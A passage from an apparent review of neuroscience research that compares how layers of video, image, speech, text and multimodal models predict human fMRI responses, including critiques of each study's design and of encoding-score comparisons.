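| ViViT-B | Video | Classification | 89 million | Worse, especially in early visual areas |
| BLIP-L | Images and text | Captioning | 470 million | Worse, especially in early visual areas |
| Llama3-8B | Text | Next word | 8 billion | Similar or slightly better |
| CodeLlama-7B | Text and code | Next word | 7 billion | Similar or slightly better |
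| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Video and text | Next word | 7 billion | Remains high |

At the first two depths, ViViT-B best matched V1 and V2, while LLaVA-OneVision best matched most other regions. At the last layer, LLaVA-OneVision best matched every region. The text models did worst in early visual areas and better in higher visual areas and the language network.

Han and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction helps a model keep its match to the brain up to the last layer, and that it works best when combined with multimodal training. The three next-word models did keep their match better than ViViT-B and BLIP-L. But ResNet-50 was also trained to classify, and its match improved towards its last layers, so classification alone cannot explain ViViT-B's decline.

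Region-layer correspondence could explain part of the decline in late layers, because they usually match early visual areas poorly, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. When the researchers compared the models with small spheres of tissue throughout the brain, the late layers of ViViT-B and BLIP-L did worse everywhere that the middle layers had matched.

Three layers are also too few to locate a peak. Apart from the last layer, the researchers sampled nothing in the upper half of any model, where many speech and image models in other studies predicted the brain best. A model whose brain alignment "remains high" from the middle layer to the last could have a clear peak in between.

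### Which pairs isolate one factor

No two of the six models differ only in their input modality or only in their training objective, so no pairwise comparison isolates the effect of either.

| Pair | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Next-word prediction, similar size | Modality, but also the underlying language model |
| BLIP-L and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Vision and text | Objective, but also size (about 15 times), training data, and images or video |
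| ResNet-50 and ViViT-B | Classification | Images or video, but also design and training data |
| Llama3-8B and CodeLlama-7B | Text, next-word prediction | Training on code, and the generation of Llama |

The first pair comes closest to isolating modality. LLaVA-OneVision matched the brain better than Llama3, but it received the clip itself, while Llama3 received one sentence about it. The advantage could come from the extra information in the frames, regardless of what LLaVA-OneVision learned from video during training.

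The second pair is a weak test of the objective, partly because a captioning model also learns to predict the next word from a picture. Han and colleagues also seem to have sampled different parts of the two models. BLIP-L's 24 layers match the number in its image encoder, while LLaVA-OneVision's 28 match the number in its language model, which receives the output of a complete image encoder. LLaVA-OneVision's early layers therefore come after much of the visual processing, which may be why they already matched higher areas well. As with Whisper's encoder, a layer's relative depth depends on which part of the model researchers count.

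The experiment lacks a vision-only model that predicts what comes next and a text model that does not, so it cannot show whether the training objective has the same effect in both modalities.

In *One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos*, Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues (2025) also used RSA with the same 102 clips and ten people, but they compared 99 image and video models, which let them change one factor at a time. Among models trained to recognise actions, those that combined information across frames matched early visual areas better than those that processed each frame separately. Among models that processed frames separately, training on actions instead of objects improved the match to higher areas.

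The second comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because the object models learned from ImageNet photographs and the action models from frames of Kinetics videos. The researchers also took each model's score from its best layer, so these results show how well a model matches the brain but not at what depth it matches best.

Sartzetaki and colleagues' comparison of architectures is more relevant to depth. They found that convolutional networks and Transformers reached similar top scores, but their scores changed differently across layers. The opposite trends in ResNet-50 and ViViT-B could therefore come from their architectures.

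### Next-item prediction and middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the training objective shapes a model's layers, though it includes no brain data. The researchers tested every layer of several text models on 32 tasks, such as sorting reviews or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

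To find out why, they measured how each layer arranges its activations. Their main measure, *prompt entropy*, describes how widely the token vectors of a single passage spread out. Let λᵢ be the amount of spread along the i-th of a set of independent directions, and pᵢ its share of the total. The entropy is

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction, and log 10, or about 2.3, if they spread equally over ten directions. A low value means the layer has compressed the passage, so that its tokens have similar vectors.

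A second measure, curvature, is the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next. It is low when the vectors follow a nearly straight path. A third group of measures tests whether a passage's vector stays nearly the same after the researchers add typing errors. In the text model Pythia-410M, all of these measures were strongly related to how well a layer did on the tasks.

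Pythia's entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger versions. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues suspected that the training objective caused the difference, since Pythia predicts the next token and BERT fills in masked words.

They checked this with five image Transformers, scoring each layer by how well a simple classifier could use it to name objects:

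| Image model | Training objective | Most accurate layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Name the object | Last |
| BEiT | Fill in masked patches | Last |
| MAE | Fill in masked patches | Last |
| DINOv2 | Match a "teacher" network's output | Last |
| AIM | Predict the next patch | Intermediate |

Only AIM had the dip in entropy seen in Pythia. AIM takes the same kind of input as the other four models but has an objective like Pythia's, so Skean and colleagues conclude that the objective, not the modality, produces the pattern. One possible reason is that AIM's last layers specialise in predicting the next patch.

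This is good evidence that an image model can behave like a text model, but it comes from a single image model. AIM also differs from the others in more than its objective. Like Pythia, it restricts attention mostly to earlier tokens, so the restriction could cause the compression. Researchers discard MAE's separate decoder after training, so the last layer they test never had to produce the missing patches.

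The text results do not fully fit the explanation either. Mamba also predicts the next token, but its entropy was much flatter than Pythia's. BERT's intermediate layers beat its last layer without strong compression. The training objective may therefore contribute to the middle-layer advantage, but next-token prediction is not necessary for it.

Prompt entropy is low in the middle of Pythia, and Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle of text models. These results can both hold because prompt entropy compares the tokens within one passage, while Cheng and colleagues compared different passages. A layer can give the words of one passage similar vectors and still keep that passage distinct from others.

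López-Cardona and colleagues link the stronger performance of middle layers on text tasks to brain studies in which middle layers predict activity best. The link is less straightforward for images, because DINOv2's last layer is the most accurate for naming objects, but early layers of image models best predict early visual cortex. Task accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to choose the best layer for every brain region.

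The objective could also help explain why Cheng and colleagues' speech models peaked later than their text models, which all predict the next word. But BERT's middle layers predicted the brain best in Toneva and Wehbe's experiment, even though BERT does not predict the next word. Comparing how well each layer of AIM and MAE predicts the same fMRI data would be a more direct test. If the objective determines the best layer, AIM should peak earlier than MAE in higher visual cortex.

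### Different best layers with the same inputs

The best layer can also differ between models that take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output. In *Correlating instruction-tuning (in multimodal models) with vision-language processing (in the brain)*, Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025) compared InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS, which take a picture with a written instruction and answer in text. All three models had instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as requests. The brain data came from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

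The researchers gave each model ten instructions, such as describing the picture or naming its main colour. They averaged each layer's vectors over the words of the answer, fitted encoding models, and found the best layer for each voxel. In all three models, the part the researchers tested has 32 layers.

| Model | Best layers, early visual areas | Best layers, higher visual areas |
|---|---|---|
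| InstructBLIP | Later | Middle |
| IDEFICS | Later | Middle |
| mPLUG-Owl | Later | Later |

For higher visual areas, the best layers therefore moved from the middle to later in the stack, although the modality, number of layers and brain recordings were the same. Oota and colleagues suggest that the models' different language decoders explain the shift. But all three decoders are derived from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so its original training is unlikely to be the cause. Differences in how developers connected the image encoder and trained the combined model seem more likely to matter.

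InstructBLIP and IDEFICS reverse the usual correspondence between brain regions and layers. This is not very surprising, because the layers belong to a language model that receives a picture only after an image encoder has processed it, so its first layers have no special connection to edges or other simple features. The maps also show which layer predicted each voxel best but not by how much, so some of the differences could come from voxels that all layers predict about equally well.

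Oota and colleagues also compared InstructBLIP with BLIP-2, the model it is built on. InstructBLIP predicted visual cortex better, especially when the instruction asked how things in the picture interacted. The difference may come from instruction tuning, but it may also come from answer length, because BLIP-2 often answered with just "yes", "no" or a colour, and averaging over such a short answer gives the regression less information. The comparison used scores averaged over layers, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning changes which layer predicts best.

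Results for text models are mixed even for overall scores. López-Cardona and colleagues describe one study of 25 models in which instruction tuning raised brain alignment by 6% on average, and another that found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

To separate the effects of objective and modality, researchers would have to train at least two models on text and two on video. In each pair, one model would predict the next item and the other would fill in masked items. All the models would need the same design, number of layers and amount of training, and the text would have to describe the same events as the video. Researchers would then score every layer on the same voxels, using the same method to turn tokens into predictors. Training several copies of each model from different random starting weights would show how much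 the best layer varies by chance.

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares both training objective and modality on the same video clips, but two recent studies cover part of the question about objectives. Höfling and colleagues tested 26 indoor-scene networks that differ only in their tasks. These networks would be well suited to testing whether the objective changes which layer predicts best, but the study compares their scores, not the depths of their best layers.

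Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, did compare depths, using the same ten people's responses to 1,000 training clips and 102 test clips. Their two main models, Helios and Wan-2.1, have 40 layers each, and Helios's developers made it by fine-tuning Wan-2.1. Both are diffusion models, which generate video by removing noise from it step by step. The noisy version of a video is a mixture,

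z(σ) = (1 − σ) · z(0) + σ · ε

where z(0) is the clean video in compressed form, ε is random noise, and σ sets the share of noise. Helios received the three-second clip and generated the next second. Wan-2.1 received a noisy version of the clip and reconstructed it. The table gives the share of explainable variance that each model predicted, using its best layer and noise level.

| Region | Helios, generating the future | Wan-2.1, reconstructing the clip |
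|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | .240 | .240 |
| Other early visual areas | .317 | .310 |
| Dorsal stream | .299 | .272 |
| Ventral stream | .396 | .329 |
| Motion-sensitive areas | .436 | .363 |
| All visual cortex | .334 | .301 |

Generating the future gave better predictions in higher visual areas but made almost no difference in early ones. The best layer for visual cortex as a whole was layer 11 in Helios and layer 8 in Wan-2.1, counting from 0. Their relative depths were .30 and .23, a much smaller gap than Cheng and colleagues found between speech and text models.

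Bang and colleagues interpret the higher scores as indirect evidence that visual cortex predicts what will happen next. But Helios matched the brain best at the first step, when the future frames were still noise, so its information about the clip must have come through attention to the clean frames that people had watched. Its activations could be as much a good summary of the present as a prediction, which would be a simpler explanation of the scores. Wan-2.1 had only the noisy clip, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

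The small shift in the best layer is also weak evidence that the training objective doesn't affect which layer predicts best. Helios and Wan-2.1 both learned to remove noise from video, so their objectives differ much less than next-word prediction and object naming do. Helios also started from Wan-2.1's weights.

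## Models that combine sight, sound and language

People watching a film see, hear and follow speech at the same time, so researchers can test video, audio and text models on the same brain activity. The three together predict this activity better than any one alone. The gain is largest in association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information from several senses, and there may be none in primary visual cortex. There is less evidence about layers. One system learned how much weight to give each layer. The weights were highest in middle layers for video and in middle and later layers for text, and were spread across a wide range of layers for audio. But the system used the same weights for the whole cortex, so researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of modality from that of brain region.

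### Three models feeding one predictor

TRIBE, a system built by d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), came first among 263 teams in Algonauts, a competition to predict fMRI responses to films. The researchers used recordings of four people who had each spent more than 80 hours in the scanner watching the sitcom *Friends* and four films. TRIBE takes its features from three existing models, whose weights stay fixed.

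| Input | Model | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama-3.2-3B | Each word of the transcript with the 1,024 words before it |
| Audio | Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0 | The soundtrack in 60-second pieces |
| Video | V-JEPA 2 | 64 frames from the preceding four seconds |

The basic version of TRIBE uses only the upper half of each model's layers. Twice a second, it averages the layers between relative depths of .5 and .75 into one vector and those from .75 to 1 into another. A linear map reduces each modality's input to 1,024 numbers, and TRIBE joins the three results end to end. A new eight-layer Transformer then combines information across time. A separate linear map for each person predicts the average activity of the voxels in each of 1,000 small patches of cortex, called parcels. During training, TRIBE randomly blanks out one or two of the inputs so that it also learns to predict from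 the rest.

The average encoding score was .31 and fell to .23 without the Transformer, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from ridge regression. Dividing by the noise ceiling gives a correlation of .54. Squaring this gives the share of explainable variance, about 29%, which d'Ascoli and colleagues describe as 54%.

TRIBE v2 uses the same three models with far more brain data. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on 25 people and tested it on 695 others, with more than 1,000 hours of fMRI in total. It predicts about 20,000 points on the cortical surface instead of 1,000 parcels. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports that the video features come from layers 20 and 39 of V-JEPA 2's 40 layers, about halfway up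 and at or next to the top.

The developers chose these layers in advance, so neither version measures which layer predicts best. Leaving out the early layers also makes early visual cortex harder to predict, as does averaging V-JEPA 2's vectors over all the patches in a frame. The researchers expected this averaging to lower scores in that region.

### Which parts of the cortex each input explains

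To measure what each input contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE on some of the inputs only.

| Inputs | Average encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text | .22 |
| Audio | .24 |
| Video | .25 |
| Text and video | .30 |
| Text, audio and video | .31 |

Text and video were the best pair, and adding audio raised the score by only .01. One likely reason is that much of a sitcom's soundtrack is speech, which the transcript already covers. In TRIBE v2, the single inputs ranked in the same order.

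The scores behind these averages differ greatly between regions. The researchers mapped these differences by masking two of TRIBE's inputs and scoring the predictions from the third. In *MIRAGE*, Gocke, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf (2026) instead removed one input at a time and measured how much the score fell. Their system, also called MIRAGE, predicts the same four people's brain activity but takes all its features from one model, Qwen3-Omni, which accepts text, sound and video.

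| Input | Where it predicts best alone (TRIBE) | Where removing it hurts most (MIRAGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Occipital cortex and parts of parietal cortex | Visual areas towards the back of the brain |
| Audio | Temporal cortex near the auditory areas | Primary and secondary auditory cortex and nearby areas |
| Text | Large parts of parietal and prefrontal cortex | Language areas in the temporal and inferior frontal lobes |

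The maps match in the sensory areas but differ for text. In TRIBE, text is the best single input in much of prefrontal cortex, whereas in MIRAGE no single input dominates parts of lateral prefrontal cortex. These findings can both be true, because text may be the best single input even if the other two together make up for most of its loss when it is removed.

MIRAGE's map probably understates the importance of each input. MIRAGE takes its features from Qwen3-Omni after the model has mixed the three inputs, so the text and sound features also carry some information about the video. Removing the video features therefore does not remove all the information about the video.

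The advantage of text in prefrontal cortex may also come more from longer context than from language itself. Llama receives several minutes of dialogue for each word, while V-JEPA 2 receives four seconds of film. The text-only version of TRIBE kept improving as the context grew to 1,024 words. TRIBE's own Transformer can reduce the imbalance by combining video features over about two and a half minutes, but V-JEPA 2 itself never processes a whole scene.

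### Combining inputs helps most in association areas

For each parcel, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the full TRIBE with the best of its three single-input versions. The gain reached 30% in association areas such as prefrontal cortex and the area where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. In TRIBE v2, gains were largest around that junction, at up to 50%, and smaller in prefrontal cortex. In primary visual cortex, the full TRIBE did worse than the video-only version.

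The benefit of combining inputs is harder to judge in auditory cortex. TRIBE came close to the noise ceiling there, so there was little left for a second or third input to explain.

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that TRIBE captures interactions between modalities. The gains alone do not show this, because a parcel contains a great many neurons, and some may respond to what people see while others respond to what they hear. Suppose that a video model's predictions correlate with a parcel's activity at r₁, a text model's at r₂, and the two sets of predictions are uncorrelated. The best weighted sum of them then has a correlation of

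√(r₁² + r₂²)

If r₁ and r₂ are both .20, the combined score is .28, a gain of 41%. That is as large as most of the gains in TRIBE v2, even though nothing in the example responds to a combination of sight and language.

MIRAGE's largest gains over a linear regression were in the visual network, where it scored about .13 higher. Both used the same mixed features from Qwen3-Omni, so the difference comes from MIRAGE's more powerful predictor, not from the extra inputs.

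### What joint training adds

TRIBE combines separately trained models, while other models learn from several inputs at once. The internal layers of these other models might combine sight and sound in a way that resembles the brain. Dong and Toneva (2023), in *Vision-Language Integration in Multimodal Video Transformers (Partially) Aligns with the Brain*, tested this with MERLOT Reserve, which learned to fill in masked text and sound in 20 million YouTube videos. It has a 12-layer image encoder and a 12-layer audio encoder, whose outputs feed into 12 joint layers.

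The researchers used fMRI recordings of six people watching *Friends*. They gave the model the same scenes with pictures and sound, with sound only, and with pictures only. They then fitted an encoding model to each joint layer.

Adding pictures to the sound improved predictions in language regions at joint layers 1 and 9 to 11. The improvement was significant in the angular gyrus, the right middle frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate cortex. In the angular gyrus, it disappeared when the researchers removed information about the masked word or sound from the activations. Pictures therefore seem to improve predictions there mainly by helping the model identify what someone is saying.

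Adding sound to the pictures improved predictions in visual areas at layers 4 to 12, even in V1. This seems to conflict with TRIBE, where extra inputs lowered the score in V1. The likely reason is that the picture-only version of MERLOT Reserve was weak, so almost any additional information about the scene could help. It received one frame every five seconds, and the researchers used its activations at the masked position, where it had been trained to predict words and sounds.

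Dong and Toneva contrast the late benefit, at layers 9 to 11, with the middle-layer peaks of text models. Adding pictures helped most at those layers, but the model did not necessarily predict brain activity best there. The benefit could be largest in late layers because the sound-only scores fall faster there. A survey, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), reports that intermediate layers of a multimodal video Transformer predicted brain activity best. The same model can predict best in its intermediate layers and still benefit most from pictures in its late ones. As with Whisper, the relative depth also depends on which layers researchers count. Layers 9 to 11 are at .75 to .92 within the joint stack, but at .88 to .96 if the 12 layers of a separate encoder come first.

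Dong and Toneva also tested for information that arises only when pictures and sound are combined. They took the activations for the two inputs together, removed what the picture-only and sound-only activations could predict, and fitted an encoding model to the remainder. This model predicted activity in language regions no better than chance. The joint layers had therefore passed useful information from one input to the other, but there was no sign that they had created new information that the brain also represents.

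After the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about television scenes, the remainder did predict activity in the angular gyrus better than chance. Scores there rose mainly in the early and middle joint layers, while the top layers predicted brain activity worse than before. This fine-tuning therefore favoured lower layers, whereas brain-tuning moved the best layer of speech models towards the top. The inputs stayed the same in both cases, so the training changed the layer profile.

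*Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) compared two jointly trained models, ImageBind and TVLT, with three video models and two audio models. ImageBind has a separate encoder for each kind of input and was trained to give matching pictures and sounds similar vectors. TVLT processes video and sound together in one 12-layer stack. The researchers fitted encoding models on six people's brain responses to two feature films and tested them on responses to a nature documentary.

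Both joint models predicted several language regions, early visual cortex and a motion-sensitive area better than the video models did. They beat the audio models in every region except one that responds to objects. Removing the video models' features from ImageBind's activations made its predictions worse, but removing the audio models' features made little difference. TVLT's predictions depended on both sets of features.

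The advantage in early visual cortex again differs from TRIBE's result, but the models here differ in training data and size as well as in their inputs. ImageBind's combined output has 2,048 numbers per scan, against 768 for each video model, so the regression has more features to predict from. The researchers compared the joint models using features from their last layer. A video model with good early layers might still have predicted early visual cortex best.

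Gocke and colleagues made a closer comparison by using one model, Qwen3-Omni, in two ways. In the mixed version, all three inputs went through its language module together. In the unmixed version, the video features came from its vision encoder alone, the audio features from its audio encoder alone, and the text features from the language module given only the transcript.

| Predictor and test material | Unmixed features | Mixed features |
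|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, new season of *Friends* | .204 | .223 |
| Linear regression, unfamiliar films | .104 | .134 |
| Transformer, new season of *Friends* | .282 | .291 |
| Transformer, unfamiliar films | .174 | .195 |

The mixed features did better than the unmixed ones every time, especially on unfamiliar films. Gocke and colleagues attribute this to interactions between the inputs that the model learned in training. However, only the mixed video and audio features had passed through a 48-layer language module, which could also explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send the video and the sound through the language module separately, each without the transcript.

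### How much weight each layer gets

Most encoding studies score each layer separately or choose a few in advance. MIRAGE instead learns how much to use each of the 48 layers in Qwen3-Omni's language module. For each input and moment in the film, it gives layer l the weight

π(l) = exp(s(l)) / Σₖ exp(s(k))

where s(l) measures how well the layer's activations match a learned vector, called a query. The weights are positive and add up to 1. MIRAGE then takes the weighted sum of the layers, after a linear transformation. It has 24 queries for each input, each with its own weights, so it can use several mixtures of layers at once.

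The table shows where the weights were highest, averaged over queries and moments.

| Input | Layers with the most weight | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 25–30 | .52–.63 |
| Text | 25–30, and a second group at 35–40 | .52–.63 and .73–.83 |
| Audio | Spread widely over the middle layers | No clear peak |

Layers 0 to 10 got little weight for any input. The audio profile is broad partly because it averages some weights concentrated near layers 25 to 30 with others spread over roughly layers 10 to 25.

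This evidence is unusually relevant to whether the best layer depends on modality, because the three inputs share one network, one training history and one set of brain recordings. The best-predicting layers for the three inputs overlap. Those for audio are no later than those for text, whereas they were later in the separate speech and text models that Cheng and colleagues compared.

That does not rule out an effect of modality. Sound reaches the language module only after passing through a separate audio encoder, which may already have extracted the words. Counting the encoder's layers too would make the preferred layers for audio deeper. The same problem affects video, and it also affected the instruction-tuned models that answer questions about pictures.

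The weights also can't be used to compare brain regions, because MIRAGE learns them for each input and uses the same ones for all 1,000 parcels. They could look the same whether or not V1 matched earlier layers than prefrontal cortex did. Gocke and colleagues leave an analysis by parcel to future work.

A layer's weight also doesn't measure its encoding score. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so MIRAGE could give nearly all the weight to one of them when another would have predicted almost as well. Scoring each of the 48 layers separately, for each input and parcel, would show how much the choice of layer matters.

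Learning the weights improved predictions. On a new season of *Friends*, MIRAGE scored .310, while a version with the same mixed features but a fixed choice of layers scored .291. The fixed version used the same two averages as TRIBE, from the upper half of the stack. Increasing the number of queries from 1 to 32 helped less, raising the score by only about .006. After combining 15 trained versions, MIRAGE scored .323 on that season and .227 on unfamiliar films, compared with .320 and .215 for TRIBE's competition entry.

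### From stories to films and back

If a brain region represents the same idea whether people hear about it or see it, an encoding model fitted to the region's responses to stories should also predict its responses to films. *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this with five people who listened to about two hours of stories and watched two hours of short film clips.

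They used BridgeTower, a Transformer trained on pictures with captions, and gave it either the words of the stories or frames from the films. Its vectors for words and pictures are not fully interchangeable, so the researchers used a separate set of captioned photographs to fit a linear map M from picture vectors to caption vectors. Leaving out the delays, the predicted response to the film was

ŷ(film) = X(film) · M · w(story)

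where X(film) contains the picture vectors and w(story) the weights fitted on story responses. For the reverse test, they mapped the story vectors into the picture space and used weights fitted on the films.

Weights fitted on stories predicted responses to films in many parietal, temporal and frontal areas. Outside visual cortex, they often did almost as well as weights fitted on films. Film weights also predicted responses to stories in these areas, but much less well than story weights, and especially badly in auditory cortex. The poor result in auditory cortex is unsurprising, because this area responds to the sound of speech, which film frames do not contain.

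The difference between the two directions may come from the material. Stories include abstract ideas and develop over many minutes, whereas the film clips mostly showed concrete things and lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The clips therefore provided little data for fitting weights that predict how a voxel responds to abstract ideas such as a promise or regret.

In visual cortex, transfer produced negative correlations. A voxel that responded strongly to seeing something tended to respond less than usual when people heard about it. To check whether this was systematic, the researchers used some of the scans to find such voxels, reversed the sign of their weights, and tested on the remaining scans. The average score across the cortex rose from .005 to .023 for story to film, and from .003 to .010 for film to story. Visual cortex therefore carries some information about what people hear, but with the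 opposite sign. Tang and colleagues note that earlier studies reported similar reversals when people think about something they cannot see, though the cause remains unclear.

Joint training contributed little to the transfer. The researchers repeated the test with RoBERTa, a text model, and a vision Transformer, the two models BridgeTower's developers had started from. With a linear map between them, the two models scored .0219 for story to film, compared with .0230 for BridgeTower, and .0074 for film to story, compared with .0097. Most of the shared structure was therefore available from models trained separately on text and pictures.

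BridgeTower's layer 8 had the highest average score across the cortex. But for the main results, the researchers chose the best layer for each voxel, so the transfer did not depend on a single layer working well in every region.

### Regions that respond to the same concept in words and pictures

Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for such shared regions without using a model to find them. In their fMRI data, 17 people thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" or "emotion". Each concept appeared in sentences, in clouds of related words, and with pictures. For each voxel, the researchers listed the average response to every concept in each format and calculated

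C = [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)] / 3

where r is the correlation between two lists of 180 responses. C is high if the same concepts produce strong responses in all three formats. Voxels with reliably high values clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: one in the temporal lobe, one in the inferior frontal lobe, and one on the underside of the brain near higher visual cortex.

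The researchers then fitted encoding models with 15 Transformers, some trained on text alone and others on text and pictures. Across 360 cortical areas, the more consistently an area responded to concepts, the better the models predicted it. This correlation was .79 for sentences and .74 for word clouds, but only .17 for pictures, because the models also predicted visual areas that respond to a picture's appearance rather than its concept. The overall pattern remained after adjusting for noise.

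In the region near higher visual cortex, predictions improved with consistency (average correlation .33) but not with how strongly voxels preferred sentences to meaningless strings (.01). This is evidence that text models can predict a region's responses for reasons other than its role in language, as they do when they predict visual responses from captions.

The models did not differ strongly in how well they predicted brain activity. When given only text, the models trained on pictures had about the same RSA scores as the text models they were built on. Adding the pictures to the input raised those scores, most clearly in the region near higher visual cortex.

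The main weakness is that the concept's name appeared in every format, even as a label on the pictures, and participants were told to think about what the word meant. A voxel could therefore respond consistently because people read the same word three times. This is especially a concern for the region near higher visual cortex, which lies next to an area that responds to written words. Repeating the experiment with unlabelled pictures and spoken sentences would remove the shared word from the screen.

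## What comparisons across modalities can and cannot establish

A high encoding score means that a layer's activations help a regression predict a brain region's response to certain stimuli. It does not by itself show that the layer and the region work alike, or that one modality is closer to the brain than another. Scores depend on the recording, the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary, the timing of the stimuli and the metric. Some of these factors can also change which layer predicts best.

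### Scores from different recordings

The largest DINOv3 scored about .45 in its best voxel and about .10 on average. So if an image model scores .45 in visual cortex and a speech model averages .10 over the whole brain, the difference does not show that the image model is better.

Dividing each score by its noise ceiling removes part of the problem. If the ceiling were .75 for the visual voxels and .15 for the whole-brain average, the two scores would become .60 and .67, and their order would reverse.

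Researchers define the ceiling in different ways. A ceiling based on other people's brain activity leaves out responses that are stable in one person but differ between people. An encoding model fitted to that person can predict some of those responses, so its score can exceed the ceiling. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) reports that one layer of a 12-billion-parameter text model reached the ceiling on a reading dataset, which would be surprising if the ceiling were a true maximum.

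The ceiling also sets only the top of the scale, and the baseline can differ between datasets. Lin and colleagues measured how well trivial facts about a text predict brain activity without a language model. In an fMRI dataset of people reading short passages, each sentence's position and length in words gave a score of .149. In a dataset of people listening to stories, each word's position in its sentence gave .039. A language model that scores .20 would therefore exceed the baseline by about .05 in the first dataset and .16 in the second.

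Even with both ends of the scale fixed, scores from separate datasets would measure different things. Someone looking at photographs in silence hears no speech, so their brain recordings can't test how well a speech model predicts responses to speech. Separate datasets can establish that each kind of model predicts well on its own material, but researchers need the same people and the same stimuli to rank the modalities.

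### What extra dimensions do to a regression

A regression with more predictors is more likely to include useful ones. In most Transformers, every layer produces vectors of the same length, so vector length cannot explain why one layer predicts better than another within a model, although it can raise one model's scores above another's across all layers. Effective dimensionality, the measure of spread that Tuckute and colleagues used for audio networks, does change from layer to layer, so it could contribute to differences between layers.

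Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured effective dimensionality in 568 layers of convolutional image networks, using 10,000 photographs. Layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted electrode recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and fMRI responses in an object-sensitive area of human visual cortex. The relation held when they compared the same layer across networks, which has the same number of artificial neurons in each. It also held among untrained networks, and with RSA instead of regression. It was absent in monkey V1, where the recordings used only simple textures as stimuli.

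Elmoznino and Bonner used simulations to show why a high-dimensional network should predict the brain better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. A layer with few directions scores well only if they happen to be the ones that the brain region uses. A layer with many directions is likely to include some of them by chance, and the regression can pick those out and ignore the rest.

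Effective dimensionality also tended to rise with depth in these networks, so some of the late layers' advantage in predicting higher visual cortex could come from their higher dimensionality.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, did not find such a simple relation. They tested 516 layers from 32 image networks, and effective dimensionality was not well correlated with how accurately a layer predicted visual cortex. Their theory explains why it need not be. For ridge regression, the prediction error after training on p stimuli is

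E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ · Eᵢ(p)

Here Wᵢ is the share of the brain's response that lies along the i-th direction of the layer's activations, and Eᵢ(p) is roughly the fraction of that share that the regression still fails to predict. Eᵢ(p) depends on how the activations are spread across directions, because a regression learns faster along directions in which they vary more. Wᵢ depends on whether those directions match the brain's responses. Effective dimensionality measures the spread of the activations but not this match.

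A layer's spread and match can vary independently, so Canatar and colleagues combined the spread of a network's first layer with the match of its last layer, and the reverse. In monkey V1, the spread of the early layers gave lower errors, and it made little difference which layer supplied the match. In inferior temporal cortex, the match of the late layers gave lower errors. Region-layer correspondence may therefore have different causes in different regions. An early layer can predict V1 best mainly because of how its activity is spread, whereas a late layer predicts higher visual cortex best because it contains more of the relevant information. The V1 result is less certain because it rests on 135 textures, of which 81 were used to fit the regression.

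The formula also implies that the best layer can depend on the length of the recording. Consider an invented case with two layers:

| Share of the brain's response | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Along strong directions, learned quickly | 70% | 50% |
| Along weak directions, learned slowly | 0% | 45% |
| Not in the layer at all | 30% | 5% |

With a short recording, the regression learns only the strong directions, and layer A scores 70% to layer B's 50%. With a very long recording, it also learns the weak directions, and layer B scores 95% to layer A's 70%. Canatar and colleagues warn that model rankings may change with the size of the training set for this reason. The same would apply to layers, so a peak from a one-hour story is not directly comparable with a peak from 20 hours of podcasts.

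The two studies may disagree about effective dimensionality because Elmoznino and Bonner used mostly one architecture and averaged each feature over all positions in the image, while Canatar and colleagues mixed convolutional networks with Transformers and kept the positions. Replying to a different study with a similar negative result, Elmoznino and Bonner argue that architecture itself changes effective dimensionality, so values are comparable only between similar networks. If they are right, the measure is hard to use across modalities, because text, speech and image models nearly always differ in architecture.

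For text models, a more direct control is an untrained copy, which has the same design and vector length but has learned nothing about language. Lin and colleagues first tested 25 trained models with up to 66 billion parameters on two fMRI datasets and three datasets of reading times. Larger models predicted better on three of the five datasets. They then compared trained and untrained copies at four depths in the Pythia family, whose vectors have between 512 and 5,120 numbers.

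The untrained copies also improved with size, and on four of the datasets they did so at every depth. The trained copies' advantage over them shrank significantly with size in 14 of the 20 tests. On three datasets, including both fMRI ones, the advantage fell to zero at a few billion parameters. Ridge regression gave the same pattern as ordinary regression.

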